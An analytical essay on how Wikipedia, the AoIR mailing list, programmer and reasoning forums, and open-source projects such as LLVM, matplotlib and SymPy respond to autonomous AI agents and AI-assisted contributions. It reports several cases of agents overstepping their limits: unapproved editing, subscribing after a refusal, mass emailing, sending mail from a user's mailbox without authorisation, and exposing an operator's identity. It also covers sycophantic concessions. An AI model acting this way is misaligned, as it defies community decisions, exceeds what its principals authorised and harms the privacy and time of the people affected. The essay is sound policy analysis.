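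Editors had already been arguing about this since mid-February on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion forum. By the time The Wikipedian described the thread, more than 36 people had posted over 140 comments. Some thought the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent doesn't have to be fast to cause concern. They had the better argument, because that rule depends on speed or scale. A few wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. One editor answered that it made no difference to how they should proceed. That is true of the block, but it would matter a good deal to anyone asking whose judgment the articles expressed.

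Even if Jacobs had applied for approval, the Bot Approvals Group would have been very unlikely to grant it. "Write about what you find interesting" does not describe a task precisely. The policy also generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context and would normally need a person's attention, such as correcting spelling. Choosing a subject, judging sources and composing an article depend on context far more than spelling does. In *The Interrogation* the agent describes itself as something between a bot and a person that the policies were not written for. They were certainly not written with language models in mind, but on a plain reading the agent was a bot.

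### A name without an account

Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, and the community strictly enforces a rule against "outing", or revealing another editor's real identity. The bot policy is compatible with that rule because it asks for the operator's Wikipedia account and does not require a legal name. Other editors can question, warn or block that account without learning who owns it.

With TomWikiAssist, editors had a man's full name but, as far as published reports show, no account from which he would reply. They couldn't easily confirm the name without searching for him on other websites, and posting what they found could have broken the rule. According to the agent, one editor asked it to identify Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and later sent an email asking "Is this Bryan?" The agent declined the request and did not answer the email. According to The Wikipedian, the agent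 had volunteered Jacobs's name and then complained that editors were asking for his identity.

Whether the agent broke the rule depends on whether the disclosure counts as Jacobs's own act. Under the bot policy, a bot's account counts as an alternative account of its operator. If that applies here, Jacobs in effect named himself, which people are free to do. But nothing suggests that he wrote or approved the message. If the agent's messages are not his, a program exposed a private person, and editors should have hidden the name whether or not it was correct.

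The name turned out to be correct, and Jacobs soon gave interviews under it. But an agent could just as easily give a wrong name, and a stranger would then receive the emails. It seems safest for editors to treat a name from an agent as an unverified claim about a third party, hide it, and ask the operator to come forward from their own account. Editors lose little by doing this, because an administrator can block an account without knowing who runs it.

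### Was the block an overreaction?

Jacobs thought so. Gizmodo reports that he used that word and objected to the attempts to halt the agent and identify who was behind it. He had not expected such a strong reaction. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying that people seemed "really quite disoriented and terrified", and that he was trying to empathise with them. In the interview that Al Jazeera reports, he argued that agents could remove technical barriers to contributing, such as formatting and referencing. He thought the agent had taken the most ethical course by disclosing what it was. He also accepted full responsibility for its errors and said he partly regretted the effect on some editors.

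His case is strongest on damage. According to The Wikipedian, the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than harm to the encyclopedia, and the agent itself complained that editors barely mentioned its edits. It had also been honest when asked. According to ForkLog, Lebleu told 404 Media that editors were fortunate the bot had operated openly. Blocking an agent soon after it confesses could lead other operators to have theirs keep quiet. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, connections that make a program's traffic look as if it comes from someone's home. It was much closer to what editors feared, though nothing links it to Jacobs's agent.

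The editors' case would hold even if the articles were good. One of them, Headbomb, whom the bot policy quotes, compares approval to a driving licence, which even a skilful driver needs. An agent's article also breaks an informal social contract, described on Wikipedia's page on large language models, under which editors put significant work into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A patroller who wants to be sure of the agent's article has to check every citation.

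Editors were also thinking about the agents that might follow. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), Lebleu said that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site on a far larger scale than a person can, even a person using a language model. Villa (2026), a lawyer who once worked for Wikimedia, spent a day in April talking to Wikipedians about AI and found that they experienced it as an "outright high-volume assault". TomWikiAssist was not such an assault. But any operator could give the same reason Jacobs did, that the encyclopedia had gaps and an agent might fill them decently, and the same volunteers would have to check all of the results.

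The block was a modest measure. The policy allows any administrator to block an unapproved automated account without prior discussion, and it recommends a soft block, which stops the account but lets the person behind it edit from another. Jacobs could still have written about Long Bets himself. The attempts to trace him through LinkedIn and email are harder to defend, because editors needed someone to reply to them on Wikipedia, not his employer or work history. Jacobs accepted responsibility in interviews, but neither The Wikipedian's account nor the agent's post describes him joining the talk page discussion, where editors had asked their questions.

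### The guideline of 20 March

When the agent was editing, Wikipedia had a short guideline on text from language models, which editors had adopted on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). It ruled out using a model to write new articles from scratch. That covered the agent's new articles, including Long Bets, but not its changes to existing pages.

On 20 March 2026 editors replaced an earlier guideline with a broader one. The new guideline, Wikipedia's *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. The new guideline first called these improvements "refinements", and Information Age quotes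 a later, narrower wording, "basic copyedits". Editors may also use a model to help translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias into English, subject to further rules.

Maiberg reports in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that the vote was 40 to 2. This is consistent with the Reporters' Lab account, which describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Reporters' Lab that he liked the spirit of the rule but did not think it was strict enough.

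TomWikiAssist probably helped the proposal but did not cause it. Lebleu drafted it with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who deal with machine-written text, and told 404 Media that earlier attempts had struggled because editors were divided. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lebleu describing "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry". Administrators had also been receiving more and more reports about language models for months. The problems Lebleu wanted the guideline to address included both agents and people pasting in text from chatbots.

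The guideline restricts text according to where it came from, whoever submits it. In Manita and Amari's terms, it therefore rules out not only delegation but also the AI-generated contribution, even one that a person has checked line by line. An older rule is more lenient. It lets administrators delete a new page without discussion if it contains things that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as references to works that do not exist or a chatbot's remarks to its user. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces that rule under the heading "LLM-generated pages without human review". A machine-written article could satisfy the older rule if a person reviewed it carefully, but the March guideline would still forbid it. Neither of the guideline's exceptions could have covered TomWikiAssist's articles, which were neither a person's own writing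 nor translations.

The ban was still in place in October, when Lebleu discussed it in an interview for IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). No separate rule for agents seems to have followed. An agent that sorts pages into categories or repairs broken links writes no article text, so its operator would still have to go through the bot policy. In June, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales, who does not set its editorial rules, said in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that he would not let an agent edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". He thought agents could instead alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. The agent would still choose subjects, as Jacobs's did, but an editor would decide whether each one belonged in the encyclopedia and would write the article.

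## Discussion forums and mailing lists: agents that speak for a member

People read messages in a discussion partly to learn what the others think, so it matters more who sent a message than who wrote a Wikipedia article, which readers can check against its references. On 15 October 2026 an AI agent called Velvet Vale introduced itself on AIR-L, the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), a scholarly society. The list has more than 7,500 subscribers. Its administrators removed the agent about an hour later.

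### An introduction and a refusal

In *Introduction*, Velvet Vale (2026) described itself as "an AI identity" that could form opinions and write "without a human scripting every sentence". It had been reading the list for several weeks, and it asked whether an AI that openly identified itself could take part in an intellectual community. It did not claim to be conscious or to have academic credentials, and it promised to stop posting if members did not want it there. It gave Velvet Vale as its consistent public name, although the message came from an account named Velvet Despot.

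Ten minutes later, Julian Hopkins, a learning technologist at the University of Glasgow, sent the first reply. He did not accept that the agent was an independent entity, and thought its creator should introduce it and explain its purpose so that the others could decide whether to take part. Eight minutes after that, Alex Hanna refused consent to an agent "ingesting the messages on this list". Dozens of subscribers sent similar refusals, according to Infobae's *Un agente de IA entró sin permiso a un foro de expertos* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*. Some called the agent creepy or abusive, and some left the list.

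AoIR had already turned the agent down. In *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann dates the refusal to early September and says the agent then subscribed through the automated sign-up. According to AoIR's *Mailing List* page, the association reviews a sign-up form before it confirms a subscription, so the review evidently failed.

The rules in force at the time did not mention AI, but AoIR's *Mailing List Rules and Etiquette* required subscribers to give their real full names and to be ready to prove their identity, if necessary with a CV. It also let the association refuse anyone without explanation. An agent could hardly have met those conditions. Infobae reports that AoIR afterwards adopted a formal policy against agents, while Huxiu's *AI混进学术圈，人类第一反应是“叫家长”* (2026) says that AoIR had barred bots all along. The explicit ban may be new, but AoIR's earlier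 rules already excluded this agent.

Kettemann considered it an ethical violation that the agent ignored a refusal and then pretended to respect the community's right to choose its members. The agent's message did leave out the refusal, so its promise to withdraw if unwelcome meant little. It is less certain that the agent was pretending. The message mentions an earlier enquiry to the list's owner, so the program must have given the model some record of it, but no published account shows whether that record included the owner's answer. Subscribers had reason to object either way, because the person running the agent should have made sure it stayed out.

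### An operator who had not been reading

One subscriber searched the web for the agent's creator, found nothing and left the list. Another emailed the agent to ask who ran it and, according to Huxiu, got the name Kevin Quinn. On 17 October Quinn himself wrote to some subscribers and offered to answer questions. AoIR asked him to stop emailing its members without permission.

Quinn lives in Oklahoma and has no academic background. He said in an interview that he had created Velvet Vale for company, was unaware of most of its emails, and had not directly told it to defy the administrators. He didn't feel guilty, and argued that an agent with bad intentions would not have admitted what it was. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that he found the academics' outburst hilarious and would have expected one like it from people on Reddit or Twitter.

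Before his name was known, subscribers suspected a scam, a covert experiment, or a publicity stunt by AoIR. One subscriber suggested that an ordinary person had told an agent to follow academic discussions about AI. Wired later confirmed this, according to Infobae.

If Quinn's account is right, he gave an agent an email address and a broad interest, and the model introduced itself to 7,500 strangers without being told to. Asking whether he would have written the same message makes little sense, since he apparently had no wish to join the list and had no known opinion on the question the agent raised. Velvet Vale took part in a scholarly discussion without speaking for anyone in it. Hopkins had asked for a person to explain the agent's purpose. Quinn was willing to try, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator was unwilling for six days. But Quinn could not explain much about the emails because he hadn't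 read them.

Sarah T. Roberts, AoIR's president, wrote to members on 19 October. According to Huxiu, she said that whoever creates and runs an agent must answer for its behaviour, whether or not they told it to defy the administrators. This seems right, because Quinn could make a second subscription possible without ordering it, just by leaving the agent's mailbox unattended. But AoIR could do little to penalise him, because he had no membership or scholarly reputation to lose.

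An agent's operator does not always take over the conversation after being found. From June to September 2026, an agent called ColonistOne sent about 2,150 emails to academics, journalists and AI researchers, asking among other things whether someone had already found its results. Jack Parnell, the English software developer who runs it, had given it a marketing task. He told Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* that he let the emails continue because he wanted to give the agent "creative autonomy". When one professor raised the matter with Parnell, the agent emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy".

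### What subscribers had consented to

The refusals of consent were awkward for AIR-L because its messages are public. AoIR's rules warn subscribers that their messages go into a public archive and that others can easily copy and circulate them. The rules contain no agreement to every use of those messages, although Heute concludes from the warning that everyone who joined had given one. Someone who pins a letter to a public noticeboard knows that a stranger may photograph it, but has not agreed to whatever the stranger does with the photograph. Kettemann likewise holds that public access has never meant consent to every use.

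Roberts asked members to consider how a complaint about privacy fitted a list with an open archive. She was sure that AI companies had already trained models on her messages, mostly without consent. Infobae reports that she thought the meaning of consent was worth discussing and offered to organise a meeting about it. The day before Velvet Vale appeared, a company had advertised on the same list a licensed collection of old messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Several members took the coincidence as proof that conversations like theirs were already for sale as training material.

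Two kinds of processing were at issue, reading and training. To read a message, an agent sends the text to a model, usually on a company's computers, to get a reply or a note. Training on the text changes the model itself, so the text can influence what the model later writes for other people. Reading a message does not by itself train the model, but the company may keep the text and train on it later if its terms allow. Subscribers did not know which company was receiving their messages or what Quinn's agent kept in its notes.

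If reading by an AI requires every sender's consent, however, the objection covers much more than Velvet Vale. A subscriber who asks an assistant to summarise the day's messages sends the same text to the same kind of company. Kettemann points out that programs had collected the archive for years without protest from members. He explains the different reaction with the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that a machine becomes disturbing when it seems almost human. A simpler explanation is that Velvet Vale had asked whether it could take part, so people could reply "I do not consent", whereas programs copy an archive without asking.

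Some subscribers wanted the agent to get approval from an ethics committee. This would have made sense for a university experiment, but Quinn wasn't conducting one. AoIR's earlier refusal was a better reason to remove the agent, and AoIR could enforce it without deciding who may copy twenty-five years of messages.

### Letting an agent in with its operator

Kettemann sees a practical case for admitting agents that identify themselves. As with the block on TomWikiAssist, excluding them may reward agents that hide what they are, and agents already assist human members. He would draw the line between participants who can answer for what they say and those who cannot. He thinks researchers should set the conditions on which agents may join.

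A proposal on another mailing list shows what such a condition might look like. The list belongs to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, and its chairs said in April 2026 that a rule blocking bots would remain. Quin (2026), a subscriber with no connection to the AIR-L case, suggested letting a bot read or post only if the human who sent it was also a participating member. He worried mainly about patents, and asked how a bot could sign the intellectual property agreements that people sign when they help write a standard. Those agreements exist partly to prevent anyone from contributing an idea and later demanding payment from everybody who uses it.

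Quin's rule would have kept Velvet Vale off AIR-L because Quinn was not a member. If he had been a member, the rule would have given the other subscribers someone to address. The rule would also need to require the member to read the replies, because Quinn could have joined the list, continued to ignore his agent's emails, and been no better at answering questions.

An agent that uses a member's own account creates a different problem, because other members may not know it is there. Zhao Ying, a professor at Ludong University in China, described such a case in Nature on 12 October. According to Huxiu, Zhao asked ChatGPT to find research on restoring the ecology of the Loess Plateau and repeatedly told it to continue. ChatGPT then emailed other researchers from Zhao's connected mailbox to ask for raw data, and attached a summary of Zhao's project. Zhao found out when ChatGPT reported that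 it had sent the emails.

Researchers replied to the emails with data, and some of the exchanges made further collaboration possible. Zhao still objected that giving a program access to a mailbox does not authorise it to write to people in the owner's name. Those who answered presumably thought that Zhao had asked them, and Zhao had not chosen what they learned about the project. An agent that writes from private material risks disclosing it. Huxiu also describes *CI-Work*, a study by researchers from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which gave nine models 125 simulated workplace tasks that involved both useful and sensitive information. Depending on the model, between 15.8 and 50.9 per cent of the results disclosed at least one sensitive item.

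### Hacker News and LessWrong

In March 2026, Hacker News, a forum where programmers and founders discuss links, added a guideline against comments that an AI has generated or edited, on the grounds that the site is for conversation between humans. Daniel Gackle, the site's chief moderator, had told users in December 2022 that Hacker News had never allowed bots or generated comments, and that its existing rules already excluded them.

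The guideline clearly excludes an agent that comments by itself. Read literally, it also excludes a person who writes a comment, asks a chatbot to make it clearer, checks the result and would defend every word. Most open-source projects that allow AI would accept the same amount of help with code, and even Wikipedia's guideline permits basic copyedits. The stricter rule for comments has some justification. Users of a program mostly care whether it runs correctly, not whether the programmer's own wording survived, but an awkward or hesitant sentence in a comment may be useful because it shows how sure the writer is.

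The moderators admit the rule is hard to enforce. A two-sentence comment may contain nothing that distinguishes a careful person from a model, and a person can edit the usual signs out of a longer one. On the web standards list, a message quoted by Daniel Hardman predicted that within a few years readers' "internal slop detectors" would fail even at their most sensitive. If that happens, the rule will depend on users' honesty. Honest users can still learn from it what others on the site expect, but it will restrain them more than it restrains someone who runs a hundred accounts.

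LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, instead considered what the person had contributed. Its March 2025 policy let people use AI for writing and research if they added significant value, met a high standard and vouched for everything in the result. They could not include claims they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. The policy accepted a heavily edited comment that Hacker News would now reject, if its author had met these conditions.

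LessWrong judged nearly all posts by autonomous agents under the same rules as posts by people using AI. A post that no person had checked would normally fail, because nobody had added anything to the model's text or could vouch for it. Under the one exception, an agent could post without a human collaborator if it had little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. The exception made sense on a forum concerned with what advanced AI might discover or conceal, but it has little bearing on an agent that joins a forum to chat about digital culture.

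Both forums' rules are hard to apply to someone who approves an agent's comments without much thought. Someone can have a post open for twenty minutes and read very little of it. Under LessWrong's standard, moderators could still ask the person how they had verified a claim, and someone who had done so would usually be able to answer.

### Judging a comment by its content

MJ Rathbun demanded that matplotlib's maintainers judge the code and ignore the coder. A similar demand is more reasonable in a discussion forum, because an argument does not become invalid when a model writes it. If an agent finds a gap in a proof and the forum's moderators delete the comment, members will go on believing the flawed proof.

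According to Huxiu's summary, the philosopher Neil Levy makes a related argument about academic papers. He argues that an AI that finds a gap in a paper's argument and suggests a serious objection has done work that might earn a human colleague co-authorship. Levy rejects the usual objection that an AI cannot take responsibility for the whole paper, because many human authors cannot either. The person who analysed the data, for example, may not understand every detail of the experiment.

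David Resnik and two colleagues, whom Huxiu also cites, argue that today's AI research agents should not be credited as authors. They say scientists owe it to their peers to explain work that others question, correct their mistakes and accept the consequences of misconduct, and that there is not enough evidence that an AI can understand and take on those duties. Levy is right that human authors rely on one another, but an author who cannot check a colleague's calculation can name the colleague, who can be made to answer for it. If an unattended agent did the calculation, there is no such person to name.

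The argument from content is strong for anything readers can test themselves, such as a proof, a quotation or a line of code, but much weaker for testimony. When a moderator tells AIR-L that members of her forum felt betrayed after a researcher quoted them, the others learn something only if the forum existed and she was there. A model can write the same sentence about a forum that never existed. The argument is also weak when it matters how many people hold a view. If forty members oppose a new rule, the organisers learn that it will be unpopular, but they would learn almost nothing from forty messages sent by one person's agents.

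Conversation adds a reason that doesn't apply to a finished paper. People answer one another partly to change someone's mind. A subscriber who spends an hour answering Velvet Vale may get a gracious reply, but Quinn said he wasn't reading. Some of the list's 7,500 subscribers would probably learn from the answer. Still, most people would want to know beforehand that the participant they hoped to persuade was a program, especially one that could write a new objection every minute.

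The case for human authorship can also go too far. Everyone gets some of their ideas from other people, and someone who hears a good argument from a friend may repeat it without saying where it came from. If a member gets an argument from a chatbot, thinks it through and comes to believe it, they hold that view as sincerely as anyone else. Other members can fairly ask them to understand the argument, believe it and be there when someone replies, but have much less reason to care who worded it.

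The Hacker News guideline creates a problem for some members, particularly those who write in a second language. A researcher who thinks in Portuguese might write her own comment in uneven English and ask a model to fix the grammar. The idea is hers, and the correction helps others follow it, whereas a strict ban leaves native speakers with an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Someone with dyslexia may need similar help, as may someone who dictates because typing hurts and uses AI to turn halting speech into sentences. An exemption for disability would help them only if they were willing to tell strangers about their disability.

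A model that edits a member's post for language may also change its meaning, for example by turning "this might cause harm" into "this causes harm". Readers would then miss her doubt, which was part of what she wanted to say, and the people who most need language help may be least able to notice the change. She can reduce the risk by asking the model to correct only grammar, or by posting the original beside the edited version. Both seem better than telling her to stay silent or write badly, and in both cases she decides whether to speak and the model only helps with the wording.

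### When a member's agent gives way

Suppose Marta, a longstanding member of a list like AIR-L, thinks researchers should ask permission before quoting even public forum posts. She is busy, so she gives an agent her old messages and lets it argue her position under her name. It does this well for two days. Then Tom, another member, objects that people who post abuse will never give permission, so her rule would make abuse very hard to study. The agent replies that he is right and that abusive posts should be an exception.

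Marta would not have conceded this. She thinks a researcher can describe an abusive post instead of quoting it, since describing it requires no permission and makes the writer harder to find. By the time she opens the thread, Tom has drafted a passage for the list's ethics guide saying that even Marta accepts the exception.

A concession like this is quite likely. Models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy, and participants on the web standards list noticed this. Adrian Gropper quoted a message from a subscriber who described three recent exchanges in which a human member or another model had contradicted a model's solution. Each time, the model's side either left the discussion or answered ambiguously. Three exchanges are a small sample, but they show what Tom might encounter.

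Tom can still rely on his own argument. If abusers' refusals are a good reason for an exception, they were a good reason before the agent agreed. But he can't treat the agent's agreement as evidence that an experienced opponent considered his objection and found no answer. Marta did have an answer, and nobody on the list heard it because the agent gave way. An agent that usually predicted her views correctly would not solve this, because Tom couldn't tell which reply was wrong.

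Whether Tom should have checked with her depends on how the message was labeled. If it carried her name and did not mention an agent, he was entitled to treat the concession as hers. She should explain what happened in the same thread and help him correct the draft. If the message was labeled as written by an agent without her review, he should have asked her before citing it as her opinion. Such a label would protect him from the mistake, but he might reasonably decide not to spend two days debating a program.

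Marta should not be able to keep the agent's good arguments and disown its concessions. That would give her the credit for a successful debate and leave the others to deal with the agent's errors. She can change her position, as any member can, but the others should be free to hold her to a message sent under her name until she corrects it. If the list used messages to record votes or promises about patents, it would be safer to require Marta to confirm each vote or promise herself before it counted.

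She could have avoided most of this by letting the agent draft replies and deciding herself whether to send them. She would then have read Tom's objection before anyone answered it, and could have told him about paraphrasing.

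## Open-source projects: rules that permit assistance and refuse delegation

Since January 2026, the LLVM project has required its contributors to read what an AI wrote before anyone else has to read it, which is roughly what Marta should have done. LLVM is a collection of software for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run. A mistake in a compiler can affect every program built with it, so LLVM's maintainers have good reason to worry about code that nobody has read.

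### What LLVM requires of a contributor

LLVM's developers explained why they adopted their policy in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (2026), the note attached to the change that adopted it. They had always received some nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal rule against them, but during 2025 they received more and more that language models had helped to produce. Reid Kleckner, who wrote the proposal, closed its pull request on 16 January. According to It's FOSS, an earlier draft followed a proposal from the Linux distribution Fedora and contained vague phrases such as "owning the contribution". Kleckner replaced them with duties that a reviewer might be able to check. The project council announced in the forum thread *LLVM AI tool policy* that it had found broad support and expected to refine the policy with experience.

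LLVM's policy lets contributors use whatever tools they like, provided they read and review everything a model generates before asking another member to look at it. The rule applies to text as well as code, including design proposals, bug reports and comments. A contributor who checks a patch line by line but submits a chatbot's explanation of it unread still breaks the rule.

The contributor is "always the author" and is fully accountable for the contribution, including for copyright, so a contributor whose model reproduces somebody else's code cannot blame the model. The clause stipulates that a contribution expresses the contributor's judgment. That would be false if the contributor had never seen the code, but contributors are required to read everything, which gives them a chance to accept or reject each line, and it seems fair to hold them to the result.

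Contributors should also be able to answer questions about their work during review. Manita and Amari take this to mean answering without consulting the AI again, and a DevClass article that Longterm Wiki reproduces gives the same reading. The policy doesn't contain those words, although it does discourage contributors from passing a maintainer's feedback to a model, because nobody learns anything that way. The stricter reading probably matches what the maintainers want. Still, a contributor who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar part of the compiler, understands the explanation and replies in their own words has met the purpose of the rule. A reviewer can't see how the contributor arrived at an answer and has to judge by whether it makes sense.

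LLVM requires contributors to label work that contains a substantial amount of generated material, for example with a line in the commit message that begins "Assisted-by". It uses the label to inform reviewers, not to track which parts of the code a model wrote.

The ban on agents follows from these duties. LLVM prohibits agents that "take action in our digital spaces without human approval", and the ban also covers programs that post review comments no person has read. An agent may still prepare a pull request if a person reads it before it is submitted. The OpenClaw skill for fixing issues would break this rule even with its confirmation question switched on, because the operator approves a list of tasks and never reads the changes.

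LLVM bans AI assistance outright only for beginner issues. It explains that fully automating such a fix wastes a chance to learn, but the rule covers any use of AI tools to make the fix. It therefore seems to exclude a beginner who asks a chatbot what an error message means, even though they would probably learn more that way than by giving up.

### Contributions that cost more than they give

LLVM's policy is mainly meant to protect reviewers' time. It borrows the idea of an "extractive contribution" from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A contribution is extractive if the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs what the project's maintainers gain from it. Suppose a contributor generates a 500-line patch in two minutes that makes a rarely used command slightly faster. If a maintainer needs an afternoon to be sure that it breaks nothing, the patch is extractive even if every line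 is correct.

By this measure, many people's first contributions have always been extractive, but LLVM's maintainers reviewed them anyway as an investment in the newcomer. An unattended agent's patch comes with no newcomer to invest in, so the patch alone has to be worth the reviewer's time.

A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why it is worth reviewing. The contributor can make the contribution smaller, simpler or more useful. If it doesn't improve, moderators can lock the conversation. LLVM cites as an example of good practice a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning, so the reviewer had less to take on trust.

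LLVM admits that nobody can weigh these costs and benefits objectively and leaves the decision to the maintainers. The weakness is that maintainers have to start reviewing a pull request before they can tell that it isn't worth their time. Manita and Amari found no limit on the number of submissions in any of the six sets of rules they compared, but such limits exist elsewhere. The Kilo Code project, which develops a coding tool, for instance, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at once.

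Some people objected that the policy was too strict, and others that it was too permissive. In the forum thread, one participant complained that it "effectively" excluded non-programmers who wanted to contribute code with AI's help. Another answered that software from LLVM runs on most of the world's computing systems. A critic in the DevClass article thought an overly permissive policy betrayed the project's "duty of care" to its users. The complaint about non-programmers is accurate, because someone who can't program can't answer questions about a change to a compiler. They can still report a bug in their own words, which may be more useful to LLVM than a fix nobody can defend. The exclusion would be harder to justify in a project where mistakes do less harm.

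### An exception for a bot with willing reviewers

LLVM made one exception within two months, for a bot that would repair its Bazel files. Bazel is a tool that builds programs from source files. LLVM supports it but doesn't require ordinary contributors to keep the Bazel files working, so a small group that includes developers at Google repaired them by hand several times a day. In *AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, the group proposed a bot that would generate each repair with AI, test it and open a pull request, which a person would then review and merge.

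This broke the policy, because the bot would open the pull request before anyone had read the repair. The group could have complied by having a person read each repair and then submit it. One participant in the same discussion didn't see what anyone would gain from that. If the bot opens the pull request, the public record shows that a program wrote the change and a person then reviewed it, perhaps with corrections. The same things have happened if a person submits the bot's work and merges it at once, but the record is less accurate.

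The project council approved the bot because the relevant reviewers "accept responsibility" for its submissions, and added that the decision was not a precedent. Kleckner closed the pull request, *Add exception to AI tool policy for Bazel build fixer* (2026), on 5 March. The policy shipped with LLVM 23.1.0 includes the exception.

The decision is sensible, though it fits the argument about extraction better than it fits the clause that the contributor is always the author. The people who have to read the bot's work asked for the bot, know what it does and can switch it off, whereas a maintainer who receives work from a stranger's agent has not agreed to any of this.

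### Matplotlib's ban and SymPy's gap

Matplotlib's rule on agents is stricter than LLVM's. According to Manita and Amari, its contributing guide lists as unacceptable any external AI tool "directly interacting with the project", including by opening issues or pull requests or by commenting. Read literally, this excludes an agent that opens a pull request even after its operator has read and approved every line. The operator would have to submit the work by hand. The rule gives maintainers something they can observe, since they can often see that a bot account opened a pull request but can't see whether somebody approved it.

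The guide also requires contributors to understand a change fully and explain why it is the correct approach. Matplotlib may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub. Its maintainers used the policy to keep out the MJ Rathbun agent's code, but the policy couldn't prevent the blog post. Manita and Amari give the policy five out of five for enforcement and observe that it was the only one of the six that maintainers enforced against the agent.

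The same agent sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra and other symbolic mathematics. SymPy's developers had been discussing low-quality AI submissions since October 2025. Only weeks before the pull request, they had adopted a policy requiring contributors to understand AI-generated code and be able to defend it, which presupposes that the contributor is a person. Contributors recognised the account and flagged it. One wrote that the policy covered people who use AI tools, but that "in the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita and Amari present the remark as the community's own diagnosis, but the source they cite for it is a pull request that Manita wrote himself.

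In that pull request, of 13 February, Manita tried to fill the gap by proposing a restriction on autonomous agents and a box in SymPy's submission form where contributors would confirm that a human had checked the work. The pull request was closed on 9 March without being merged, and the issue he had opened alongside it was still open on 7 May. Manita and Amari call the gap "stress-tested and unresolved".

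The gap may matter less than that suggests. SymPy still rejected the agent's code, because its existing policy rules out submissions that no person understands, whoever sends them. An explicit ban would have given maintainers a quicker reason to close the pull request and might have persuaded some operators to stay away. But it would not have made anyone accountable, which was the contributor's complaint. Matplotlib had an explicit ban, and Shambaugh still spent a week trying to reach the operator.

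Manita and Amari also scored the six organisations on disclosure, responsibility, oversight, licensing, enforcement and reviewers' workload, with up to five points for each. LLVM came first with 20 out of 30, followed by matplotlib and the OpenInfra Foundation with 18 each, SymPy with 12, the Apache Software Foundation with 10 and the Linux Foundation with 7. The pattern behind the totals is more informative: Apache and the Linux Foundation concentrate on copyright and say nothing about human oversight, while matplotlib and SymPy do almost the reverse. A foundation that leaves code review to its member projects loses points for something it never meant to regulate. Manita and Amari acknowledge that independent coders have not yet checked the scores.

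### What 281 policies permit

*We Permit the Use of AI, but ...* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) shows how typical LLVM's policy is by comparing 281 policies on AI. The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects that had at least 100 recorded changes and some activity in 2026, looking in dedicated policy files, contribution guidelines and the files that projects write for coding agents. They found 245 policies and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, then classified them all by hand. To check the classification, two of the researchers separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90 per cent of 180 decisions.

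The search found a policy in only about one in eight popular projects, and the study's percentages describe only those with a policy. Most of the rules are also very new. In a wider sample of 92 files devoted entirely to AI, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

| Activity | Permit or encourage AI | Forbid AI | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 234 (83.3%) | 42 (14.9%) | 5 |
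| Comments and discussion | 41 | 78 (27.8%) | 162 |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 47 | 41 (14.6%) | 193 |

Projects that permit AI assistance usually set conditions. The researchers found that 67.3 per cent of the policies require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and explaining the work, and 48.8 per cent require contributors to disclose that they used AI. Only 43.4 per cent state that the contributor is accountable. None states the opposite, and many of the other projects may take the contributor's accountability for granted, as SymPy's developers did.

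Projects are much less tolerant of AI in conversation than in code. The Nix project, which makes a tool for installing software, states that "human communication must remain human", and the maintainers of the database DuckDB may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. This makes sense, because maintainers ask questions in review partly to find out what the contributor understands. Some projects, such as Directus, which makes software for managing data, let people use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages, so contributors who aren't fluent in English can still take part.

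Hora and colleagues conclude that projects still largely forbid autonomous agents. They recorded only 26 explicit bans, at most 9 per cent of the policies. The conclusion is better supported by inference from the 189 policies that require a high level of human involvement, because an unsupervised agent cannot meet that requirement. They found only three policies that clearly allow full automation. OpenClaw's own developers welcome AI pull requests as "first-class citizens" and ask only for transparency.

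Some maintainers address agents directly. The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, instruct any fully autonomous agent to stop and to record in its memory that it should leave the project alone. The maintainers of DSPy, a toolkit for programming with language models, tell agents to have their users submit the work themselves. Such instructions only work if the agent reads and follows them.

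The testing project Vitest has a better rule. Its maintainers label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a person responds. They only have to check whether someone is there to discuss the code, not prove who wrote it. But an agent that monitors its pull requests can reply within minutes, so a maintainer may still have to decide whether the reply came from a person.

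Projects give conflicting instructions on labeling AI use. Some require a label in the commit message that names the AI tool, while the developers of the Python library Requests insist that contributors remove any tag listing an AI as co-author. The Linux kernel's developers no longer require the model's name because they didn't want to give software companies free advertising. Even contributors who want to be honest can easily break a rule by accident if they follow one project's practice in another.

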